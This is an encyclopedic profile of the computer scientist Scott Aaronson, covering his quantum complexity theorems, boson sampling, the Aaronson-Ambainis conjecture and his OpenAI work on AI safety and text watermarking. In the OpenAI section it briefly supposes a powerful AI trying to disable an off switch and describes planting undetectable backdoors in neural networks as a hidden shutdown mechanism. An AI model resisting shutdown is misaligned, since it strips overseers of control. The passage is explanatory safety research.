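# Scott Aaronson: career, research and public work

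## How did Aaronson become a quantum complexity theorist?

Scott Aaronson (born 1981) is an American theoretical computer scientist who studies what quantum computers can and cannot do. He holds a chair at the University of Texas at Austin and directs its Quantum Information Center. Within his field, he is best known for theorems about the limits of quantum computing and for helping design experiments meant to show a quantum computer outperforming classical ones. The wider public knows him for his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, and his two years working on AI safety at OpenAI.

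Aaronson came to quantum computing through artificial intelligence. He entered Cornell in 1997, at sixteen, and worked mostly with Bart Selman, an AI researcher interested in how hard search problems behave in practice. He also wrote code for the university's robot soccer team, which won the RoboCup championship twice, though he takes no credit for the wins. In MIT News' *The complexonaut* (2014), he recalled that when a teammate wanted the goalkeeper to move in a certain way, he would spend two weeks proving the underlying problem intractable, and by then the team had moved on. Another student told him about Shor's algorithm, Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. Aaronson suspected it was hype, but reading about it convinced him otherwise.

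After taking his BSc in 2000, he went to Berkeley, where he had been recruited by Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher. In a podcast interview, Manifold's *Scott Aaronson*, he said he spent a year on machine learning before working his way into the group of Umesh Vazirani, who had written the founding paper of quantum complexity theory with his student Ethan Bernstein in 1993. In *OpenAI!* (2022), the blog post announcing his move to the company, he called AI "the field where I started, as a PhD student". According to the MIT profile, he chose Berkeley to study with Vazirani. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since he told the podcast's host that he had hoped to join Vazirani's group from the start.

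### Why a quantum computer does not just try everything

A complexity class is a set of computational problems solvable within a stated limit on time, memory or another resource. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input (n², say, rather than 2ⁿ). NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Satisfiability, for example, is the problem of deciding whether any setting of the n true-or-false variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Checking one setting is easy, but there are 2ⁿ of them. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

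Bernstein and Vazirani defined BQP, the quantum counterpart of P, as the problems a quantum computer can solve quickly with at most a one-in-three chance of error. They allowed that much error because repeating the computation and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as desired.

The state of n quantum bits, or qubits, assigns a number called an amplitude to each of the 2ⁿ possible strings. A quantum computer can evaluate the formula on all of these strings in one superposition, which popular accounts often describe as trying all 2ⁿ settings at once. Measurement, however, returns a single string, with probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. Measuring straight after the evaluation would give one random setting and its result, which an ordinary computer could get more easily by picking a setting at random.

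Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative. In his doctoral thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* (2004), Aaronson illustrates the point with one qubit. An operation turns state 0 into an equal mixture of 0 and 1, each with amplitude 1/√2, and turns state 1 into the same mixture with a minus sign on the 0. Applying it once to state 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with even odds. Applying it twice before measuring creates two routes to each outcome. The routes to 0 contribute +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the routes to 1 contribute +1/2 each, so the result is certain to be 1, whereas a second coin toss is as random as the first. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the contributions to wrong answers cancel on a vast scale, and for most problems there is no evident way to do this.

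Searching an unsorted list shows how much a quantum computer can do without any helpful structure. Suppose one item in a million is marked, and an algorithm can find it only by asking a black box whether a given item is the marked one. Complexity theorists call the box an oracle and the number of questions the algorithm must ask its query complexity. A classical computer needs about half a million questions on average. A quantum computer can start with an amplitude of 1/1,000 on every item, which would give a one-in-a-million chance of success if measured immediately. Lov Grover found an algorithm for increasing the marked item's amplitude at Bell Labs, where Aaronson later spent a summer as his intern. Each step adds roughly 2/1,000 in the early rounds, so the amplitude approaches 1 after something like a thousand queries, the square root of a million. Charles Bennett, Bernstein, Gilles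 Brassard and Vazirani had already proved that no quantum algorithm could improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. For satisfiability, Grover's algorithm reduces 2ⁿ trials to 2^(n/2), which is still far too many when n is large.

The result applies only to brute-force search. A real formula has internal structure that a clever algorithm might exploit, so some computer scientists distrust oracle results. They have a good example in interactive proofs, which oracle evidence had suggested were weak until Adi Shamir's theorem showed them to be very powerful. Aaronson answers that essentially every known quantum algorithm, including Shor's, treats its input as a black box at the crucial step. That is a sound reason to take the bounds seriously as limits on known methods, though an unknown method might get around them.

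### The collision problem

The collision problem has more structure than Grover's problem, which has almost none, and less than Shor's, which has a great deal. By 2000 it had become a standard test of how well researchers understood quantum queries. The task is to decide whether a function on n items is one-to-one (no two inputs share an output) or two-to-one (every output that occurs comes from exactly two inputs), given a promise that it is one or the other.

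With a million inputs, a deterministic algorithm may need 500,001 queries. A randomised one needs on the order of a thousand, because every pair of queried inputs is a possible match. For the same reason, 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. In 1997 Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp found a quantum algorithm that needs on the order of n^(1/3) queries for n inputs, or about a hundred for a million. It queries 100 random inputs and records the outputs, then uses Grover's search to look through 10,000 other inputs for one whose output is on the list, which takes about another 100 queries.

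Perhaps a quantum computer would need only a handful of queries. With a single query, it can evaluate the function on every input in superposition, measure the output, and be left with an equal superposition of the two colliding inputs that produced it. But measuring that state reveals one input and destroys the other, and a fresh run will almost surely produce a different pair. In *Quantum lower bounds by quantum arguments* (2000), Andris Ambainis listed the problem as open and noted that only the trivial lower bound was known. Existing methods relied on finding small changes to a problem's input that flip the answer. This problem has none, because every one-to-one function differs from every two-to-one function in at least half its values.

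Aaronson, still a graduate student, proved in *Quantum Lower Bound for the Collision Problem* (2001) that any quantum algorithm for the problem needs at least on the order of n^(1/5) queries. He started from a known fact: if an algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering "two-to-one" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in variables that describe the input. He then considered how the algorithm would behave on inputs outside the problem, functions that are three-to-one, four-to-one and in general g-to-one. Averaged over all such functions, the probability is very close to a polynomial in which g is the main variable, still of degree at most 2T. This polynomial must be near 0 at g = 1 and near 1 at g = 2, and because it approximates a probability, it must stay roughly between 0 and 1 for larger values of g. An inequality of A. A. Markov shows that a polynomial can rise that sharply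 and then stay within those bounds over a long range only if its degree is high, which means the algorithm must make many queries. The exponent is 1/5 because g does not always divide n, and working around that limits the range of g the argument can use. One step in the proof replaces a polynomial in many variables with a polynomial in g, and Aaronson wrote in the thesis, "I still have no good intuitive explanation for why it works."

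Yaoyun Shi closed the gap within weeks in *Quantum lower bounds for the collision and the element distinctness problems* (2001). Shi kept the idea of g-to-one inputs but applied it to a variant in which half of the function is two-to-one from the outset. This makes the probability exactly a polynomial and puts the jump in the middle of the range, where a stronger inequality applies. The resulting lower bound, n^(1/3), matches the 1997 algorithm up to a constant. Shi's proof required functions with spare possible outputs. Samuel Kutin and Ambainis later removed that restriction, according to *A polynomial quantum query lower bound for the set equality problem*. Aaronson and Shi merged their two papers for journal publication in 2004.

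The bound matters in practice because of cryptographic hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. Digital signatures rely on nobody being able to find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. If a quantum computer could find collisions in a number of queries that grew only with the logarithm of n, every hash function would be open to attack, whatever its design. The bound rules out such a universal attack. For a two-to-one function on 2²⁵⁶ inputs, a quantum attacker who treats the function as a black box needs around 2⁸⁵ evaluations, compared with 2¹²⁸ for a classical one. A particular hash function may still be insecure, since an attacker can read the published design and look for a weakness there.

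### Quantum advice

Aaronson next asked whether a quantum computer could solve more problems if it were given a hint. In complexity theory, such a hint is called advice. It has polynomial length and may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, so the same hint must work for all 2ⁿ inputs of length n. An ordinary string that short cannot store 2ⁿ separate answers, but a quantum state might seem able to, because describing it takes exponentially many amplitudes. The class BQP/qpoly consists of the problems a quantum computer can solve quickly with a quantum state as advice, however hard that state would be to prepare.

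The main theorem of *Limitations of Quantum Advice and One-Way Communication* (2005) is that BQP/qpoly is contained in PP/poly. PP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can answer correctly in polynomial time with probability above one half, however slightly. One example is deciding whether most settings of a formula's variables make it true. The theorem means that a classical hint can always replace a quantum one if the machine reading it is allowed far more computation.

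In outline, the machine starts with a uniform mixture of all possible hint states. The classical hint is a list of inputs, starting with one that this mixture would answer wrongly. The machine conditions on having answered that input correctly, which changes the mixture, and the next input is one that the new mixture would answer wrongly. Each correction cuts the probability of having answered every listed input correctly so far by a constant factor. But a true hint of q qubits has weight 2^(−q) in the original mixture and answers nearly every input correctly, so the probability cannot fall much below that weight. After roughly q corrections, no input is left that the mixture would answer wrongly, and the list is short enough to serve as a classical hint.

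Aaronson also constructed an oracle relative to which quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly even with quantum advice. For this he needed to show that if k items out of n are marked, a quantum algorithm that makes far fewer than √n queries finds all k with a probability that shrinks exponentially in k. Hartmut Klauck had published a proof of such a statement, but it contained an error.

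These results don't settle whether quantum hints ever beat classical ones. The question is hard because, given the containment in PP/poly, proving an advantage outright would also prove that small circuits cannot solve every problem in PP, which seems far out of reach. Researchers have therefore looked for an advantage relative to an oracle. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg found one in 2007 using an oracle that is itself a quantum operation, and *Separating Quantum and Classical Advice with Good Codes* (2026) gives one using a classical oracle.

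### Postselection

Aaronson soon studied conditioning on an outcome, the main technique in the advice proof, as a subject in its own right. Postselection is the power to discard every run of a computation in which a chosen event fails to happen. A computer with this power could easily solve any satisfiable formula by picking a random setting of the variables and keeping only the runs where the formula is true. No physical computer can do this efficiently, because those runs may be exponentially rare. Aaronson defined PostBQP as the class of problems a quantum computer could solve quickly with postselection, and proved that PostBQP = PP.

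The harder half of the proof in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2004) is a quantum algorithm for deciding whether fewer than half of a formula's 2ⁿ settings make it true. Let s be the number that do. Two postselections produce a qubit with amplitudes proportional to s and r(2ⁿ − 2s), where r can be any positive number. The second amplitude is positive only if fewer than half of the settings make the formula true. To find its sign, the algorithm tries values of r, each double the last, across the whole range that might be needed. If the sign is positive, some r makes the two amplitudes nearly equal, and the qubit passes a test for equality about 97 per cent of the time. If the amplitude is negative or zero, the qubit passes at most half the time, whatever the value of r.

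The theorem unexpectedly gave a simpler proof that PP is closed under intersection, meaning that if two problems are in PP, so is the problem of deciding whether both answers are yes. John Gill, who defined PP, asked in 1972 whether this was true. Running both algorithms and accepting when both accept does not work. Two probabilities just above a half multiply to just above a quarter, while a probability of one and a probability just below a half multiply to almost a half, so a no case can have a higher product than a yes case. The question stayed open for eighteen years, until Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman showed that the answer is yes with an intricate argument about rational functions. For PostBQP, closure under intersection is nearly obvious. Among the runs that survive, the machine must accept with probability at least two-thirds when the answer is yes and at most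 one-third when it is no, so repetition makes both answers reliable and the machine can accept when both are yes. Because PostBQP and PP are the same class, PP is also closed under intersection. Aaronson estimated that the proof that they are the same takes about one page.

Aaronson first proved the theorem in *Is Quantum Mechanics An Island In Theoryspace?* (2004), while studying a different question, which was what would happen if the laws of physics were slightly different. If probabilities were the fourth power of amplitudes, suitably rescaled, instead of the square, quantum computers could simulate postselection and solve every problem in PP. He took this as some evidence for why the actual rule is the square, though the argument is convincing only to people who already doubt that nature would permit such computations.

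### The thesis and after

Aaronson deliberately left the word "quantum" out of the thesis's title. His subject was what anyone can compute efficiently in the physical world, and he regarded quantum computing as a consequence of accepting current physics. Shor's algorithm had shown that either quantum mechanics is wrong, or classical computers can factor quickly, or a classical machine cannot efficiently simulate every physical process. In the first part of the thesis, Aaronson accepts the quantum model and proves limits on it, including the collision and advice theorems. In the second part, which includes the postselection theorem, he questions the model and alters it.

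The two parts meet in a chapter on hidden variables, theories in which a particle has a definite history even when nobody observes it. An observer who could see that whole history could find collisions easily, because the history can pass through both colliding inputs, while a single measurement reveals only one. The collision bound shows that ordinary quantum computers cannot match this ability in the black-box setting. A computer with this ability would still need on the order of n^(1/3) queries to search a list of n items, about a hundred for a million items, so brute-force search would not make NP-complete problems easy. Aaronson presented this model as the first good example of one that seems only slightly more powerful than quantum computing.

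During a summer in Amsterdam, Aaronson had started a website, the Complexity Zoo, to keep track of the many complexity classes. It listed more than 400 classes when he finished his thesis and over 500 by his 2024 curriculum vitae. From Berkeley he went to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for 2004–05 and then to the Institute for Quantum Computing at Waterloo, Ontario, where he stayed until 2007 and taught the course that became his book, *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*.

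## What did he contribute at MIT and UT Austin?

Aaronson joined the MIT faculty in 2007 and taught there for nine years. His best-known work from that time was motivated by two weaknesses in Shor's algorithm as evidence that quantum computers outperform classical ones. Running the algorithm at scale seems to require a large error-corrected quantum computer, and someone might still find a fast classical method for factoring, since that would not overturn anything else in complexity theory. In *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010), Aaronson and his doctoral student Alex Arkhipov looked for a simpler device whose power would depend on a safer assumption.

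### Boson sampling

In their design, n identical photons enter a network of beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors) and phase shifters, each through its own port, and detectors count how many leave by each exit. The photons don't interact, and the network stays fixed while they pass through it. Boson sampling is the task of producing outcomes with the same probabilities as such a network.

Suppose two photons enter and the detectors find one at each of two exits. Either both photons went straight through or they swapped sides. Because the photons are identical, these two histories are indistinguishable, so their amplitudes add. If the matrix of amplitudes has rows (a, b) and (c, d), the total is ad + bc, which is the matrix's permanent, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. For an even beam splitter, a, b and c are 1/√2 and d is −1/√2, so the permanent is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, while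 the determinant is −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. The probability of this outcome is the squared size of the permanent, so it is zero and the photons always leave together. Two ordinary balls, each sent to a random exit, would leave separately half the time.

With n photons, the permanent adds up one product for each of the n! ways of matching photons to exits. The determinant has the same products, but half of them have a minus sign, which makes it far easier to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves a determinant unchanged, so a computer can simplify the matrix and finish in about n³ steps. This doesn't work for permanents, and the best general methods take around 2ⁿ steps. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing permanents is #P-hard, so a fast method could also count the solutions to any problem in NP. If every entry is positive, as it is for balls, a fast algorithm can approximate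 the permanent. With complex amplitudes, the products can cancel, and even a rough approximation is #P-hard.

A photonic network only draws samples. It can't be used to calculate permanents, because a typical outcome is so rare that estimating its probability would take exponentially many runs. Even so, Aaronson and Arkhipov proved that no fast classical algorithm can sample from exactly the same distribution unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most theorists believe it has infinitely many distinct levels.

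Their argument uses a difference between classical and quantum randomness. A classical sampler is a program that takes random bits, so the probability of an outcome is the fraction of bit strings that lead to it. A standard technique can estimate that fraction with an NP oracle, which would put #P-hard problems at a low level of the polynomial hierarchy and collapse it. The technique fails on the photons themselves because nobody can rerun a quantum device with its random bits held fixed. A second proof uses Aaronson's earlier theorem that PostBQP = PP. Linear optics with postselection has the power of PostBQP, and a fast classical sampler would give a classical machine with postselection the same power, which would also collapse the hierarchy.

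Real devices are noisy and can't sample exactly either, so a fair comparison has to allow a classical algorithm some error. But such an algorithm could put all its error on the one outcome whose permanent someone wanted to know. Aaronson and Arkhipov's solution was to hide that outcome. In a random network with many more ports than photons, a small block of the amplitude matrix looks like a table of independent Gaussian random numbers, so the algorithm cannot tell which block matters. The argument then needs permanents to be hard for random matrices as well as for specially chosen ones, and it rests on two conjectures:

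- The Permanent-of-Gaussians Conjecture holds that approximating the permanent of a random Gaussian matrix is #P-hard, even if the method may fail on a small fraction of matrices.
- The Permanent Anti-Concentration Conjecture holds that these permanents are rarely much smaller than their typical size, √(n!). Without it, an error that is small by that standard might still swamp the permanent itself.

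The second conjecture is now a theorem. Many earlier attempts to prove it had failed, including one by Terence Tao, as Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026). Koehler and Leung (2026), in *Anticoncentration of the Permanent in Ginibre Ensembles*, proved that the chance of a permanent falling below a fraction ε of √(n!) is at most a constant times nε². Their proof compares random permanents with random determinants, which are much easier to analyse. The first conjecture is still open. Over finite fields, computing most permanents is as hard as computing all of them, but nobody has proved the same for approximating permanents of complex matrices.

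Single photons are hard to produce on demand, so the largest experiments use Gaussian boson sampling, a variant that feeds the network with squeezed light. In *Robust quantum computational advantage with programmable 3050-photon Gaussian boson sampling*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) described Jiuzhang 4.0, a machine built in Hefei, China, with 1,024 squeezed inputs and 8,176 output modes. It detected up to 3,050 photons at once and took 25.6 microseconds per sample. The team estimated that the El Capitan supercomputer would need more than 10⁴² years to set up the strongest classical simulation they considered, though a better algorithm could reduce that time enormously.

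This has already happened to earlier machines. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) found that the original comparisons for Borealis, built by the company Xanadu, and Jiuzhang 3.0 no longer show an advantage over simulations that exploit photon loss. Goodman, Dellios and colleagues wrote a classical sampler (*Gaussian boson sampling*, 2026) whose output is statistically closer to the ideal than the data from experiments with up to 1,152 modes. For the slowest case they used 50 processor cores, and the average job took 26 minutes. They didn't try Jiuzhang 4.0, though they expected it to need only moderately more computing.

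Jiuzhang 4.0 loses about half its light. For the original single-photon version, *Polynomial-Time Classical Simulation of BosonSampling under Any Constant-Fraction Photon Loss* (Go and Jeong, 2026) proved that losing any fixed fraction of the photons makes classical simulation efficient for most random networks. The algorithm ignores interference among more than a certain number of photons, because such interference contributes less as that number grows. Adding photons while losing the same share therefore does not restore the quantum advantage. However, the theorem needs a very wide network, on the order of 250,000 modes for 100 photons of which 50 survive. For the Gaussian version, *Classical Simulation of Lossy Gaussian Boson Sampling beyond Square-Root Regime* (Lim, 2026) gave a faster simulation, but its error guarantee is too weak to be informative at Jiuzhang 4.0's size and loss rate.

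None of these results simulates Jiuzhang 4.0, so its claim stands for now. Aaronson wrote in July 2026 that sampling experiments, including boson sampling, had clearly stopped being easy to simulate classically about two years earlier, barring a breakthrough in algorithms. He thinks their main drawback now is that checking the samples directly seems as hard as faking them.

### Why quantum speedups need structure

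In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) returned to a question raised by the collision problem, which was what kinds of problems allow an exponential quantum speedup. Shor's algorithm works because its black box holds a periodic sequence, and hardly any sequences are periodic. They proved that no such speedup exists for problems, such as the collision problem, whose answer stays the same however one shuffles the inputs and relabels the outputs. For these problems, a quantum algorithm needs at least roughly the seventh root of the number of queries that a randomised classical algorithm needs.

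They also conjectured, but did not prove, that for yes-or-no questions about arbitrary strings of bits, a classical algorithm can imitate any quantum algorithm on most inputs with only polynomially more queries. The restriction to most inputs is essential. For example, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries than a classical one to tell strings with a certain hidden periodic pattern from strings that are far from having one, yet a classical program that always answers "no pattern" is right on almost every input.

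They restated the problem in terms of the same kind of polynomial as in the collision proof. Here its variables are the input bits, and its values are probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is that if such a polynomial of degree d varies appreciably from input to input, some bit has an influence of at least 1 over a fixed power of d, however many bits there are. The requirement that the polynomial vary appreciably rules out cases like the average of a million bits, which has degree 1 and gives each bit a tiny influence, but is almost always very close to one half.

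If the conjecture is true, a simple classical algorithm can imitate the quantum one. It queries the most influential bit, substitutes that bit's value into the polynomial and repeats. Each query uses up some of the polynomial's total influence, which is at most 2T for a quantum algorithm that makes T queries, so the polynomial soon becomes almost constant on most inputs. That constant is approximately the probability that the quantum algorithm would have answered yes.

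For years the best general bound on influence shrank exponentially with the polynomial's degree, and a proof announced in 2019 turned out to be wrong. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved the conjecture in November 2026. The paper shows that some bit always has influence at least a constant times V^(5/2)/d⁶, where V is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree, so for a fixed variance the bound falls only as 1/d⁶. David Turturean, of the startup Physical Superintelligence, ran many instances of an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic in a research system that proposed, combined and tested ideas. The models produced the mathematics, and the proof checker Lean verified the result.

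In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), Blanc, Docter and colleagues gave a simpler account of the argument. For each input, the proof assigns a weight to every bit so that changing the polynomial's value by some amount requires flipping bits whose weights total at least that amount. For a bounded polynomial of degree d, the weights for each input add up to at most about d², and the degree matters only in this step. The main new step is an inequality for yes-or-no functions: if the total weight is small for typical inputs, some bit must be influential. The proof applies this inequality to the function that indicates whether the polynomial exceeds a threshold near its average. Inputs close to the threshold need large weights, because a small change in the polynomial's value flips the answer, but the inequality can tolerate them because it averages over inputs. A second proof,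 *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), appeared the same month.

The resulting simulation is far too slow to use. For a ten-query quantum algorithm, with an error of 0.1 on 90 per cent of inputs, Turturean's formula allows more than 10³⁴ classical queries. The result matters because that number grows polynomially. The theorem also affects the 1990s question of whether quantum computers provably beat classical ones when both can consult a random oracle. Blanc and colleagues showed that proving this for typical inputs would require proving a version of it without an oracle, which is beyond known methods.

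Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, objected to claims on social media that the proof had ended quantum supremacy. The theorem doesn't apply to Shor's algorithm, whose black box is periodic rather than random, or to simulations of physics and chemistry, which generally don't use a black box. Even with a random black box, it covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found that quantum computers have an exponential advantage on a search problem, where the task is to output a solution.

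### Unitary synthesis

Experts had expected the answer that the proof delivered in that case, but they were wrong about the unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in their 2007 work on quantum advice. A unitary transformation is any operation a quantum computer can in principle perform on its qubits, and most would take exponentially many steps. Aaronson and Kuperberg asked whether every such operation has a classical oracle, a black box that gives yes-or-no answers, that would let a quantum computer perform it quickly. An oracle can easily hold enough information to describe the operation, but it is difficult to use that information in a few queries without disturbing the quantum state.

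Most researchers expected some operations to remain hard no matter which oracle was used. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, produced by its AI, that a suitable oracle always exists. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that the result could matter for problems such as decoding black hole radiation if the oracle could be built efficiently, but the proof doesn't show how to do that.

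### Algebrization, quantum money and certified randomness

In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson identified a barrier to proving P ≠ NP, called algebrization. Theorists already knew that an argument that works with any oracle cannot settle P versus NP. Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs had avoided that limit by turning logical formulas into polynomials, which raised hopes that the same method might help with P versus NP. Aaronson and Wigderson gave one machine an ordinary oracle and the other a polynomial that extends the oracle's answers to a larger set of numbers. Shamir's theorem still holds in this setting, but P versus NP can come out either way depending on the oracle, so polynomial methods of this kind are not enough to settle it.

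Quantum money relies on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In Stephen Wiesner's scheme from around 1970, only the issuing bank could check a note. In 2012, Aaronson and Paul Christiano, then an MIT undergraduate, proposed notes that anyone could check. Each note is an equal superposition of the strings in a secret subspace, a set closed under bitwise addition. The checker tests whether the strings belong to that set, applies a quantum transform and tests membership in a second, related set. Aaronson and Christiano proved that a forger who could run the two tests but not see how they worked would need exponentially many queries. Other researchers broke their first concrete way of hiding the subspaces, and Zhandry later showed that a strong form of program obfuscation would hide them securely.

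Aaronson proposed certified randomness in 2018 as a use for sampling experiments. A client sends a quantum computer unpredictable circuits and demands samples back within seconds, too fast for a classical computer to fake them. The client then checks some of the samples on a supercomputer. If they favour the outcomes that the circuits make likely, they must contain fresh randomness, even if the client distrusts the machine's owner. In 2025 Aaronson and a team from JPMorganChase, the quantum computing company Quantinuum and several other institutions tried this on a 56-qubit machine. They certified 71,313 bits of entropy, checking the samples on supercomputers that together sustained 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The guarantee holds only against a restricted class of cheaters, and the amount of computation needed for checking is a serious obstacle to routine use.

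### Austin, students and awards

Aaronson moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2016. The university offered jobs to both him and his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, and the chance to build a quantum information group. He became the founding director of its Quantum Information Center, which links computer scientists, physicists and engineers. Later arrivals included John Wright in computer science, who has since moved to Berkeley, and Nicholas Hunter-Jones in physics.

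In 2016 Aaronson also posed the problem of shadow tomography, which is to estimate the results of m different yes-or-no measurements on an unknown quantum state using as few copies of the state as possible. He showed that this takes far fewer copies than reconstructing the whole state, which requires a number that grows exponentially with the number of qubits. According to Aaronson, a 2026 result reduces the number for shadow tomography to about log m times the square root of the logarithm of the state's dimension, for a fixed accuracy. The best known lower bound is about log m.

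Several of his doctoral students have continued the work described here. Shalev Ben-David, who studied with him at MIT, helped prove the bound on price lists that the Aaronson-Ambainis proof relies on. Adam Bouland and Daniel Grier, also from MIT, co-wrote a 2026 paper extending the theory of boson sampling to networks with far fewer modes. His other MIT students include Andrew Drucker and Michael Forbes, and William Kretschmer earned his doctorate under Aaronson at UT Austin.

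In 2012 the US National Science Foundation gave Aaronson the Alan T. Waterman Award, its prize for young researchers, for his work on computational complexity and the limits of quantum computers. The Association for Computing Machinery awarded him the 2020 ACM Prize in Computing "for groundbreaking contributions to quantum computing". The National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2026.

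## What did he do at OpenAI, and what came of it?

In 2022, readers of Aaronson's blog asked what it would take to get him to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He treated it as an amusing hypothetical and answered that, more than money, he would need a technical question, even a small one, that somebody could answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson decided that he was, and in June he announced that he would join the company for a year.

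He took leave from UT Austin but kept 30 per cent of his time for the Quantum Information Center and his students. For family reasons he worked mostly from home in Texas. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and told readers he would share his general thoughts on AI safety but nothing proprietary. OpenAI had recruited him by appealing to work in his own field, including Shamir's theorem, on how a weak verifier can check a far more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The company's researchers thought this was a good model for people supervising a powerful AI. Paul Christiano, his co-author on quantum money, had moved into AI safety years earlier and helped start OpenAI's safety group.

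Aaronson also addressed the worry that OpenAI wanted his name more than his work. He said he couldn't disprove it and that people would have to judge by what he produced. He added that the company's researchers had discussed the problems with him in detail, much as they would if they were sincere about safety. His one-year leave became two, and the outcome gave some support to both the worry and his reply. An OpenAI engineer built and tested his main idea, but the company's leadership decided not to use it.

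### The three questions

One of Aaronson's three initial project ideas was a theory of learning in dangerous environments, where a wrong query might kill the learner. By November 2022 he was calling this "Minesweeper learning", after the computer game where each click reveals information but may end the game. Playing Minesweeper optimally is NP-hard, so learning under danger can be intractable in the worst case. He knew of no proof that typical boards are hard and no useful bound on how often a perfect player wins. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he presented these as open problems and said he wasn't sure they would contribute directly to AI safety.

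He also wanted to know what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how hard it is to find one. A paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had just given a discouraging answer for some networks, showing that whoever trains them can plant a backdoor, a secret input that triggers any output the trainer likes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor, even with access to every parameter. Aaronson proposed using such a backdoor as an off switch. A powerful AI might try to disable an ordinary switch, but it couldn't find this one, and rebuilding itself from scratch would risk losing behaviours it wanted to keep. The backdoor proof covered only shallow networks, and he was still hoping to see a test implementation. In May 2024 he was still working on interpretability, and pointed readers to a talk on a class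 of open problems that arise both in that field and in the design of quantum supremacy experiments.

His remaining question was how weaker agents can verify stronger ones. Recognising a picture of a cat is easier than generating one, but the gap is much smaller than the exponential gap that theorists conjecture for NP-complete problems. He hoped to find out how far debates between AIs, or other interactive protocols, could widen it. In the lecture, he said that proof systems can check only what somebody has specified mathematically, and that nobody knows how to specify "the AI being nice to humans". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him for a mathematical definition of goodness in their weekly calls. Aaronson said he would keep thinking about it.

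Aaronson reported no solution to any of the three in the lecture or in his May 2024 post, *Openness on OpenAI*. By then he had identified several other complexity problems motivated by AI safety and planned to recruit students to work on them.

### How the watermark works

Aaronson's main project at OpenAI was a text watermark, a statistical signal in a language model's choice of words that the holder of a key can later detect. Most misuses he could think of, including plagiarism, mass propaganda and impersonation, depend on hiding the AI's involvement, so a way to prove it would make them harder. OpenAI could instead have stored every output and searched the archive, but the searches might reveal how other people were using the model. They would also match text that many people would write independently, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

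A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the neural network gives every possible token a probability, and separate software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Aaronson changed only how the software makes that draw.

In his scheme, the software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a pseudorandom function. The function gives each candidate token i a number r_i between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The software then picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the probability of token i.

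Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the function gives them the numbers 0.3 and 0.9. Their scores are 0.3^(1/0.75), or about 0.20, and 0.9^(1/0.25), or about 0.66, so the second token wins. The exponent lowers a less likely token's score more, so the second token needed a number above about 0.67 to beat the first token's 0.3.

With this handicap, token i still wins with probability p_i, just as in an ordinary draw. Token i scores below x when r_i is below x^(p_i), which happens with probability x^(p_i) because r_i is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability density of its score at x is p_i · x^(p_i − 1). The other tokens all score below x with probability x^(1 − p_i), since their probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. Multiplying the two gives p_i for every x, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives p_i as the probability that token i wins.

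To test a passage, the detector recomputes r for each token. It needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. Aaronson told a reader that working without the prompt and probabilities was, in some sense, the main technical problem his scheme solved. The detector then adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) over all the tokens. Each term is small for most values of r but grows without limit as r approaches 1.

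In text written without the key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because the model tends to choose tokens with large r. When two tokens are equally likely, it picks the one with the larger r, which raises the average score to 1.5. Over 100 such tokens, the expected total is 150, compared with 100 for ordinary text. That gap is five standard deviations, since the standard deviation for ordinary text is 10. An ordinary passage of that length would reach 150 by chance about six times in a million.

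With k equally likely tokens, the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For large k this is close to ln k plus 0.577, the Euler-Mascheroni constant, which Aaronson was pleased to find in his analysis. When only one token is possible, the average is 1, the same as for ordinary text, so that token provides no signal. A nearly forced token provides very little. If the model gives one token a 99 per cent chance and another 1 per cent, the average is about 1.05, and it would take more than 10,000 such tokens to produce a gap of five standard deviations.

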